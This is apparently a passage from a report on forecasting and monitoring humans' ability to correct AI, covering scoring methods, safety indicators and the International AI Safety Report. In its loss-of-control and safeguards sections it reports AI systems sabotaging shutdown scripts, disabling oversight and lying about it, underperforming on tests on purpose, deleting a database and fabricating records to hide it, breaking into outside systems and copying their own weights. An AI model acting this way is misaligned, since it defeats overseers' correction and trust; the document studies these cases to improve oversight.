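The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, averaged between 0.013 and 0.016 bits. Picking moments at random would have averaged 0.007, and the other five models did not do significantly better than that. The best moment in each window, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.129. The study could not include the newest models because their training data may have included the outcomes of the events.

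Small changes in a question's wording made a large difference to how informative its answer was. After jewels were stolen from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. One model wrote a question on whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another wrote one on whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests moved the market price by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted.

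The same could easily happen with AI corrections. Ofcom had still not ruled on Grok nine months after journalists' tests showed that the fix had failed in the app, so forecasters would learn a lot about Ofcom from a question about the ruling but little new about whether the fault could be fixed. Waiting for an official finding makes a question easier to settle but often removes most of its information. Settling a question on the earliest announcement can also make it weaker evidence. Dai and colleagues found that many of GPT-5.4's highest-scoring questions concerned public announcements or statements of intent, which moved prices but may have been weaker evidence about the final outcome.

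### Scoring forecasts that nobody can settle

Even a good set of near-term questions leaves the distant forecast itself unscored. Researchers have proposed three ways around this.

**Reciprocal scoring** (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) divides people with strong track records into two separate groups and pays each person more the closer they come to predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best strategy is to do the same.

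In a randomised experiment on questions that did have checkable answers, people using this method were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their estimates converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations hold up well with hindsight.

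The main objection is that forecasters can be rewarded for agreeing even when they are all wrong. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century, with a prize if all three forecasts match. They could all write zero without doing any work, or all copy 100 million from a quick search, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will always work hard, and they expect hard work to lead everyone to the same number, the only stable outcome is for all three to give that number.

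That second assumption is doubtful for AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. If the organisers put the two camps in separate groups, each person would do best by reporting the other camp's view. If they recruited from one camp, the method would reward that camp's shared beliefs. In both cases the score would measure how well people know their peers' views.

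**Self-resolving markets** use a later forecast in place of the outcome. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people forecast one at a time and can see all earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for how much closer they moved the market to the final forecast. Suppose the market stands at 10%, Maya moves it to 20%, and the last person says 25%. The scoring formula gives her

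0.25 × log₂(0.20/0.10) + 0.75 × log₂(0.80/0.90) ≈ +0.12

If the last person says 10%, she loses about 0.05. If everyone simply repeats the opening number, they all earn nothing from the formula.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. Their proof assumes that people are fully rational, start from the same prior and hold evidence that is independent given the true answer. People who argue about AI risk do not share a prior, and many have read the same essays. The researchers acknowledge that related methods have had few tests, with mixed results.

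The evidence is even weaker for a simpler version, an ordinary market that pays out at its own closing price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble with no fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, which the organisers settled at final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had believed that real results would decide their payments. Its success therefore doesn't show how well a market would predict if traders knew it would pay out at its closing price.

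**Short-term proxies**, such as Maya's shutdown question, can provide evidence about the distant outcome and show who forecasts well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that even modest gains, limited to a planning horizon of one to five years, could save enough lives in expectation to be worth pursuing.

The best test so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups also underestimated AI progress outside the Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they had given to the results that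 occurred on three tests of language models. Experts had given 21.4% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 43.5% on QuALITY, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

The experts did better on these tests, which is a modest reason to take their other AI forecasts more seriously, though nobody has a track record of predicting whether people will keep control of AI. Proxies are still the most useful of the three methods for correctability, because real events can prove the forecasters wrong. Reciprocal scoring is a reasonable supplement for comparing policies, if the organisers publish the results for each camp separately.

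### Conditional forecasts are not causal claims

A conditional forecast describes what a forecaster would believe after learning that an event had happened, which can be very different from the effect of making it happen. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the pandemic. Governments were more likely to impose a mandate when deaths were high, so a forecaster could expect more deaths given a mandate and still be sure that the mandate saved lives.

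The same problem affects emergency AI laws. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of turning out to be dangerous, governments are much more likely to pass an emergency law if it does, and the law halves the risk of catastrophe either way.

| | AI is dangerous (20%) | AI is fairly safe (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 10% |
| Catastrophe without the law | 40% | 2% |
| Catastrophe with the law | 20% | 1% |

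The law passes in 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 20% of cases. The conditional forecasts are then

- with the law: (0.12 × 20% + 0.08 × 1%) / 0.20 = 12.4%
- without the law: (0.08 × 40% + 0.72 × 2%) / 0.80 = 5.8%

Both forecasts are correct, and someone who took the difference as the effect of the law would conclude that it doubles the risk.

This doesn't matter for a signpost, because the passage of the law is still a reason to worry more. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately allowed non-causal links, so their rankings show what to watch, and a government should not read them as a list of things to prevent.

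To estimate a policy's effect, Karger, Monrad and colleagues ask what would happen if the government adopted it immediately and nothing else changed at first. Forecasters then don't have to guess what crisis led to the law. The government will either adopt the policy or not, so nobody can observe both outcomes, and the researchers therefore paired these questions with reciprocal scoring. The resulting estimates are only as good as the forecasters' shared understanding of the policy.

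## Leading and lagging indicators of the ability to correct AI

A forecasting question resolves once, often a year or more after it is written. To find out sooner whether AI mistakes are getting harder to fix, people need indicators they can check every month or quarter. A leading indicator changes before the outcome, while a lagging indicator records the outcome afterward. The distinction is best developed in the chemical and oil industries, partly because of an accident in which managers were tracking the wrong indicator.

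### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a tower after maintenance, and for over three hours they pumped flammable liquid in without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower overfilled. Liquid then shot out of a stack open to the air, and the vapour caught fire.

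The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board spent two years investigating the explosion at BP's refinery. According to its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP's managers had relied on the refinery's injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. In July 2004, the refinery reported its "best ever" rate to BP's visiting head of refining. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

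The injury rate mostly reflected accidents such as slips, trips and falls. It showed very little about process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. The figures that did measure process safety were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process-safety action items that staff closed fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. The stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the company had investigated none of them.

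BP's refining executives considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the injury rate had improved. The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rarer and much larger accidents.

An AI company could repeat this error with a figure such as the share of harmful requests its chatbot refuses. The figure could improve every quarter while nobody checked whether staff could still shut down a misbehaving agent.

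### Pairing indicators with controls

The Health and Safety Executive's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from the UK's workplace safety regulator, explains how to choose leading and lagging indicators. Managers list what could go wrong and the controls that should prevent it. For each important control, they describe what success looks like, then choose a lagging indicator that shows when the control has failed. Finally, they choose leading indicators by asking which steps people must get right for the control to work.

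In maintenance, for example, success means that no safety-critical equipment fails because of worn parts. The lagging indicator is the number of such failures, and the leading indicator is the percentage of this equipment that staff inspect on schedule. The guide calls this pairing "dual assurance". Besides injuries, a lagging indicator can count near misses that show an important control failed.

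Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which a poor reading goes to senior managers. The management team should set it, not the person responsible for the activity. The guide gives two rules for what to do when the indicators disagree:

- If the leading indicators look good but the lagging one looks bad, the control probably doesn't work.
- If the leading indicators look bad but the lagging one looks good, managers are probably measuring an activity too far removed from the control that matters.

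The second rule is risky when failures are rare. At Texas City, managers could have seen overdue action items alongside a long run without a major explosion and concluded that the action items did not matter. The rule is safer when the lagging indicator counts small failures, which happen often enough for a good record to be informative.

According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the agency responded to the accident by calling for a standard set of indicators that the whole oil industry could use, and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US industry's trade association, published its first version in 2010. API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, sorts the indicators into four tiers. The table below takes its names for the two lower tiers from the previous edition, *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the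 Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2016). The last column suggests what each tier might count for AI.

| Tier | What it counts in a refinery | Who defines it | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | API | Faults that caused serious harm before anyone corrected them |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | API | Faults that reached users or outsiders but did less harm |
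| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Each company | Cases in which the last safeguard stopped an agent |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management performance | Each company | Tests and drills that staff completed on schedule |

API considers only Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting, so outsiders see mostly lagging indicators. AI reporting laws also favor lagging indicators. Three of the four kinds of incident reportable under California's SB 53 require actual harm, which would put them in Tier 1. The fourth, which covers deception, resembles Tier 3.

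### Indicators for the four links

The same method works for correcting AI if we treat noticing, deciding, undoing and learning as the controls. The indicators below are suggestions, and most of the leading ones would need data that companies hold.

| Link | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator | Source | How early the leading indicator could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Share of deliberately planted faults that monitoring catches | Days from first outside use or harm to detection | Tests by the developer or an auditor; published accounts of incidents | As soon as monitoring weakens, possibly months before a real fault |
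| Decide | Share of safety warnings that a named manager answers in writing before release | Days from detection to decision | Internal logs that an auditor can read; dated statements | Days or weeks before release |
| Undo | Time to restore the previous version in a drill | Days from decision to completion, and how often the fault still appears | Drill records; retests by outsiders | At the first drill after a change that makes rollback harder |
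| Learn | Share of known past faults that the developer tests for before each release | Share of repaired faults that return within 90 days or in a later model | The developer's list of tests; a record of correction events | Before the next release |

Average time to detection, the lagging indicator for noticing faults, leaves out faults that nobody finds. OpenAI took about three days to identify GPT-4o's flattery, while its agent's breach of Medicare files in June 2026 went unnoticed until August. A company that caught only obvious faults could therefore have an excellent average. Testing with planted faults avoids this problem, although they may be easier to find than real ones.

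A company can consider a warning and still make the wrong decision, as happened with the testers' unease about the GPT-4o update. The indicator for deciding would detect a company that ignored warnings, but not one that made this mistake.

A rollback drill covers only the developer's own servers, so developers should also track the share of users whose copy of a model the developer can change or switch off. That share falls on the day a developer publishes a model's weights, perhaps long before anyone finds a serious fault.

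The indicator for learning would probably have given a useful warning about GPT-4o. Staff had already discussed its sycophancy but had no formal test for it, so anyone comparing known faults with existing tests could have seen the gap before the update went out.

### A measure can be both leading and lagging

Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which outcome it is used to track. Texas City's 607 losses of containment in 2004 were a lagging indicator of failures to contain dangerous materials and a leading indicator of a catastrophic fire. Similarly, the roughly two days OpenAI took to finish the GPT-4o rollback are a lagging indicator of that correction and a leading indicator of how quickly the company might correct its next fault.

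The Hugging Face break-in was a lagging indicator of OpenAI's ability to contain its agents. It may also be a leading indicator of the first critical try. With no past cases to compare, that depends on how closely small failures resemble large ones, which Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about.

### Three tests of an indicator

Before relying on an indicator, we should ask whether it tracks the target, how much warning it gives and how often it raises a false alarm.

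With enough past cases, analysts can check whether an indicator moved before the outcome it is meant to predict. Texas City's injury rate fails this check because it improved while leaks increased. AI companies have had few serious corrections, so for now analysts have to rely more on whether somebody can explain how the indicator and the outcome are connected. A company could also compare its drill times with the time it takes to make real corrections. If drills take an hour and real corrections take a week, the drills are missing whatever causes the delay.

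An indicator has to move early enough for someone to act on it. A warning one month before a release would give a developer time to postpone it, but would come too late for a legislature. New York's RAISE Act takes effect nine months after the governor signed the final version, and writing and passing it took additional time. Legislators would need an indicator that moves years in advance, and such indicators tend to be less precise.

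**False alarms.** These matter most when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1% of model releases lead to a fault that the developer cannot undo within 30 days. An indicator gives an alarm before 90% of those releases, and before 10% of the others. For 1,000 releases, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault lasting over 30 days** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **No such fault** | 99 | 891 | 990 |
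| **Total** | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The chance that an alarm is correct is

P = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8.3%

Eleven out of 12 alarms are false, even though the indicator catches 90% of bad releases. Catching every bad release would raise the share of alarms that are correct from about 8.3% to only 9.2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 48%. People who design indicators for rare failures should therefore usually try to reduce false alarms first.

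An alarm that is right 8.3% of the time can still be worth acting on. If a delay costs $5 million and would reliably prevent the fault, it is worthwhile whenever the fault would cost more than $60 million. Without an alarm, the chance of the fault is only about 0.1%, so the same delay would be worthwhile only if the fault cost nearly $4.5 billion. However, after ten false alarms, managers may ignore the next one.

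A developer can measure the false-alarm rate fairly quickly because good releases are common. The catch rate is harder to estimate because bad releases are rare, and catching nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Planted faults are the best available substitute for real ones.

### A warning scale for loss of control

The most developed attempt to apply warning indicators to loss of control is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. It adapts Indications and Warning, a method US intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. The paper defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain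 or reverse the results. Its framework draws on four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two crisis simulations.

In this method, an indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an indication is a documented case of it. The framework has seven indicators:

- **scheming**, or secretly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned;
- **manipulation**, or finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight;
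- **deception**, or systematically giving people false beliefs;
- **self-preservation**, or avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement;
- **unauthorised resource acquisition**, or obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond what operators allowed;
- **goal misgeneralisation**, or competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in new situations;
- **model and behaviour drift**, or gradually losing alignment over repeated deployments.

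Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe eleven kinds of evidence. For example, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common in some models but did not end it. In the framework's summary, the researchers claim evidence for all seven indicators, but in the discussion they don't assign any of the eleven kinds to unauthorised resource acquisition. One of them, models copying their own weights to an outside server in tests, comes close. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 are clearer examples of such acquisition.

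The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or deployed systems |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several deployed-system incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
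| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; or an AI pursuing misaligned goals on its own, with cascading effects |

The level rises when the evidence meets the next set of criteria, but the framework joins many criteria with "and/or", so it's unclear whether one is enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything, then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. They link this case to deception, self-preservation and scheming. It could be Level 2 because it was isolated, Level 3 because it involved at least two indicators, or Level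 4 because it involved three indicators, concealment and harm. Two coders could easily agree on every fact and still choose different levels.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not formally assign a current level, but by their criteria it is at least 2, because the database incident happened outside a test. The criteria set no time period, so one old incident could keep the level from ever returning to 1. The two lowest levels are therefore of little use as a warning.

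The 2026 break-ins show a further gap. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in controlled evaluations, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were under test, but they broke into a real company. The rule for correction events would solve this by treating a system as in use once it has affected a named outside party. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would then count as two incidents with a similar pattern, which is reasonable evidence for Level 3. IST planned to continue monitoring with the same method and to publish ways of reducing the risk.

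### What would warn earlier

Ineffective correction appears as a criterion very late, only at Level 5, alongside compromised controls and harm at scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use and people may have too little time to contain it.

Some earlier criteria are relevant to correction. Self-preservation includes an AI that returns to its old behaviour after a safety update, and Level 4 includes AIs that undermine safety mechanisms. But these criteria describe what an AI does, which fits a method designed to watch an adversary. The Health and Safety Executive asks companies to monitor their own controls as well, because a control can decay without an adversary. People may fail to correct even a passive AI system because nobody notices the fault or has the authority to act.

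In the database incident, the assistant falsely claimed that rollback was impossible, which delayed recovery. The framework counts the lie as an indication, but the delay is more direct evidence about correctability, and no level below 5 takes the delay into account.

One way to fix this would be to add a correction criterion to each of the earlier levels:

- **Level 1:** A developer's rollback drill fails or takes much longer than planned.
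- **Level 2:** A real correction fails at the first attempt, or the fault returns afterwards.
- **Level 3:** Several developers have failed corrections, or the time from detection to completion keeps growing.
- **Level 4:** A developer tries to stop one of its own systems and cannot do so for 30 days.

Under these criteria, the January 2026 tests of Grok would have counted towards Level 2, because the chatbot still produced sexualised images after X announced its block. The Medicare breach would have counted towards Level 3 only if later incidents had also taken months to detect, since a single slow detection does not establish a trend.

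The criteria for the lower levels can allow more false alarms. A failed drill might take a few engineers a week to investigate, so a company can look into every one. At Level 4, a government might order a widely used model offline, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5, so officials should confirm that the developer has lost the ability to stop the system before they declare Level 4.

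## How the International AI Safety Report tracks risk when evidence is scarce

Companies hold most of the data needed to judge whether people can still correct AI, so governments must rely largely on published research. Their main shared summary of that research is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, commissioned it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. Both cover general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of tasks, and neither recommends policies.

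### How a claim gets into the Report

In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how the report is written and reviewed. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept.

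Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a short notice on Bengio's website, that 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the panel. They give only technical feedback. The United States is not among the 29, although nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 came from there. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other American universities did help write the Report.

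OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reviewed the draft. They know their own systems best, but they have an interest in how the Report describes them. The main protection against pressure is that the writers have the final say. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. A claim that survives review by both is probably careful, though the text may also play down what each considers most important.

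### The evidence dilemma

AI abilities can change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime.

Rules based on computing power show the risk of acting early. Some laws, including California's SB 53, cover only models above a threshold of training computation. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Waiting is riskiest when nobody can undo a mistake, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

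In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn against demanding too much evidence before regulating. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence, and they argue that AI regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks. A duty to report incidents, for example, produces evidence and is fairly easy to repeal. Casper is also in the Report's writing group. The 2026 edition describes several laws of this kind without recommending any.

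This argument largely removes the dilemma for reporting duties. It is less helpful to an official deciding whether to block a particular release, because that decision must be made before the reports arrive.

### Working with thin evidence

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report is limited to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The narrower scope leaves more room for the risks that researchers understand least, but readers can't compare the two editions on the dropped subjects.

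The International AI Safety Report also separates harm that has already happened from experimental results. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media, but for risks from future capabilities they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. The two categories can soon overlap. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, months after the second edition's evidence cutoff of December 2025, was both an experiment and a real breach.

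Each section on a risk also lists evidence gaps. For loss of control, researchers lack detailed accounts of how it might happen, and they cannot easily say how likely a model must be to undermine control before governments should require safeguards. People who write forecasting questions can use these lists to ask whether anyone will fill a particular gap by a particular date.

For the future of AI capabilities, the writers borrowed four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD.

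| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can reason in standard ways and use a computer | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, under high-level direction | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
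| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios differ greatly in how much people could correct. If progress continues, an agent might do a month's worth of work between checks, and a reviewer would have far more to undo. The International AI Safety Report describes all four scenarios as plausible but gives no probabilities, so nobody can score them.

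The Report's forecasts, by contrast, can turn out to be wrong. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by 2027, and they expected 75% by 2030. The best model in the Report had scored about 25% on the test as a whole.

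OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the research group Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of the test's problems, so the comparison with the forecasts is not exact. Even so, the forecasts were clearly too low, as the institute's AI forecasts have often been. Readers could check the forecasts within a year, which they could not do with the scenarios.

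Finally, shorter Key Updates are published between editions because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a single annual report is too slow for the field. The first, which the Australian Government's *First key update* (2025) dates to 15 October 2025, covers new capabilities and what they mean for risk. The second, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), followed in November and covers technical safeguards and risk management.

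Both updates came out in the four months before the second edition, after almost nine months without one. The Australian Government's web page *Second key update* (2025), last updated on 1 June 2026, mentions only two updates, so there had apparently been no third by then.

### Noticing and undoing failures

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is close to the idea of the first critical try. The report gives no probability for loss of control, but notes that some experts find it implausible while others think it deserves attention because the harm could be so severe.

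The International AI Safety Report lists three conditions for loss of control: the AI has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The last is the easiest for people to control, since they decide which systems an AI can reach and what permissions it has.

Most of the Report's evidence about noticing faults comes from experiments. In one, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In others, models scored lower on capability tests after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. The Report adds that current models usually fail at such behaviour in basic ways, or researchers detect it. This is weak reassurance, because researchers can report only the cases they caught.

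People may also get worse at noticing faults as they come to rely on AI. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after using it for several months. In an experiment, 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

The section on safeguards describes how an operator can spot and stop bad behaviour in use by screening requests, filtering answers, reading a model's written reasoning, or shutting the system down. These tools work fairly well against accidents but less well against determined attackers. One project collected more than 60,000 attacks that made leading models break their developers' rules. Developers also report that prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, succeeded less often within ten attempts against newer models, but still relatively often.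 Reading a model's reasoning can fail too, because a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to write misleading reasoning instead.

To track decisions, the Report counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks often contain if-then commitments, such as a promise to add protections if a model could help novices build biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks rarely set numerical limits on risk, unlike rules in aviation or nuclear power, and that few outsiders have checked whether companies follow them. Companies can also change their frameworks. Three weeks after the Report's second edition came out, Anthropic replaced the policy that the Report describes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development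 when it lacked adequate safeguards.

The Report has less information on undoing failures. It notes that nobody can recall open weights, and estimates that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, people will be able to withdraw a new capability for only about a year before an open-weight model has it too. The sections on loss of control, risk management and safeguards give no figures for how often developers roll back or restrict a model, how long this takes, or how often the fault returns. A record of correction events would supply these figures.

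### Which statements could be tracked

Several statements in the second edition are specific enough for a later edition to repeat or revise.

| Statement in the 2026 edition | Relevance to correction | Difficulty in comparing it later |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete coding tasks that take people about 30 minutes, 80% of the time | Longer tasks leave more work to check | The set of test tasks changes |
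| Models more often recognise when someone is testing them | Faults become harder to notice before release | The statement has no number |
| 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 | Companies have plans for deciding what to do | A count of documents does not show whether companies follow them |
| The best open-weight models are less than a year behind closed ones | Developers cannot recall open-weight models | The estimate depends on how researchers combine many tests |
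| There was no confirmed public case of model-weight theft by December 2025 | Developers cannot recall stolen copies | Companies may not notice or disclose a theft |

According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks of under 10 minutes at the time of the first edition and of about half an hour by the second. This agrees with the Report's trend, in which task length doubles every seven months. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, which would turn nine minutes into 30.

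But the number depends heavily on how reliable the AI must be. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), the press release for the second edition, mentions coding tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The Report gives just over two hours if the AI must succeed half the time, and about 25 minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time. Comparing the press release with the first edition's figure would greatly overstate the progress.

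The tests have also changed. METR, the nonprofit that produces the estimates, introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes for a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in a March test. That is more than a fourfold increase in seven months, while the Report's trend implied a doubling. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the Report's next edition will need a new test or a less precise estimate.

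Loss of control is harder to track. Both editions concluded that the AI systems of their day lacked the capabilities to cause it, even though the second describes better planning and more ways of undermining oversight. A yes-or-no verdict like this may not change until the danger has arrived, which makes it a poor leading indicator. A forecaster could ask whether the third edition will repeat the verdict, but the answer would depend partly on how cautiously its writers word it.

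### Would a fixed set of indicators be better?

The Report does not track the same list of indicators in every edition. It can therefore drop tests that no longer work, such as those that nearly every leading model passes or whose questions have leaked into training data. It can also cover a new problem as soon as it appears, as it did when models began to recognise when they were being tested.

The disadvantage is that readers often cannot tell whether a change in wording reflects a change in the world. If one edition describes progress as "modest" and the next calls it "more advanced", the evidence may have grown stronger, or different people may have written the section. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that reviews like theirs are "static snapshots". They also advise policymakers to monitor concrete indicators, including tests on real-world tasks and the rate at which developers find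 more efficient methods. They could follow this advice with little extra work by repeating a few statements in every edition, using the same definitions, and explaining any change of method.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses fixed terms to make its judgments easier to compare. It rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how much experts agree. When it can estimate a probability, it uses words with set meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "extremely likely" at least 95%.

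In 2001, the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007, it raised this to very likely. In 2013, it judged it extremely likely that human influence was the main cause of warming since the middle of the twentieth century. The claim changed slightly, but readers could see that scientists had become more certain.

The same method would not produce a probability for loss of control, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. IPCC authors would probably assign only a "low confidence" label. But a change from "low confidence" in one edition to "medium confidence" in the next would still be more informative than two statements that expert opinion varies greatly. The labels would be more useful for narrower claims, such as that models can recognise tests, on which several groups have published results.

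Calibrated language also has drawbacks. Reviewers need time to agree on each label, and the labels mean little when a finding rests on one or two experiments. The Report cites at least one laboratory study in which a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. A confidence rating for that finding would mostly reflect how few people had tried the experiment. The IPCC also needs several years for each full assessment, and governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The AI Report can come out every year partly because no government has to approve its wording.

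The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, shortly before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) highlights the panel's view that AI is neither good nor bad in itself but needs better safeguards. The Safety Report's narrower scope is intended to complement the panel's work.

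The UN panel describes a similar dilemma, in which the evidence policymakers need may become clear only when it is too late to act. The press release that Xinhua quotes stresses the risk of waiting, while the Safety Report also describes the risk of acting too soon. Agreement between the two bodies is not independent confirmation, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel.

Bengio also has his own policy views. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that efforts to manage AI risks were progressing much more slowly than AI itself, and that this left the matter to policymakers. Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, he added that countries had a rational interest in an international agreement. The Report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any contributor or government. Separating his views from the Report's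 is reasonable, but critics have no fixed set of indicators for checking whether his views influence the choice of evidence.

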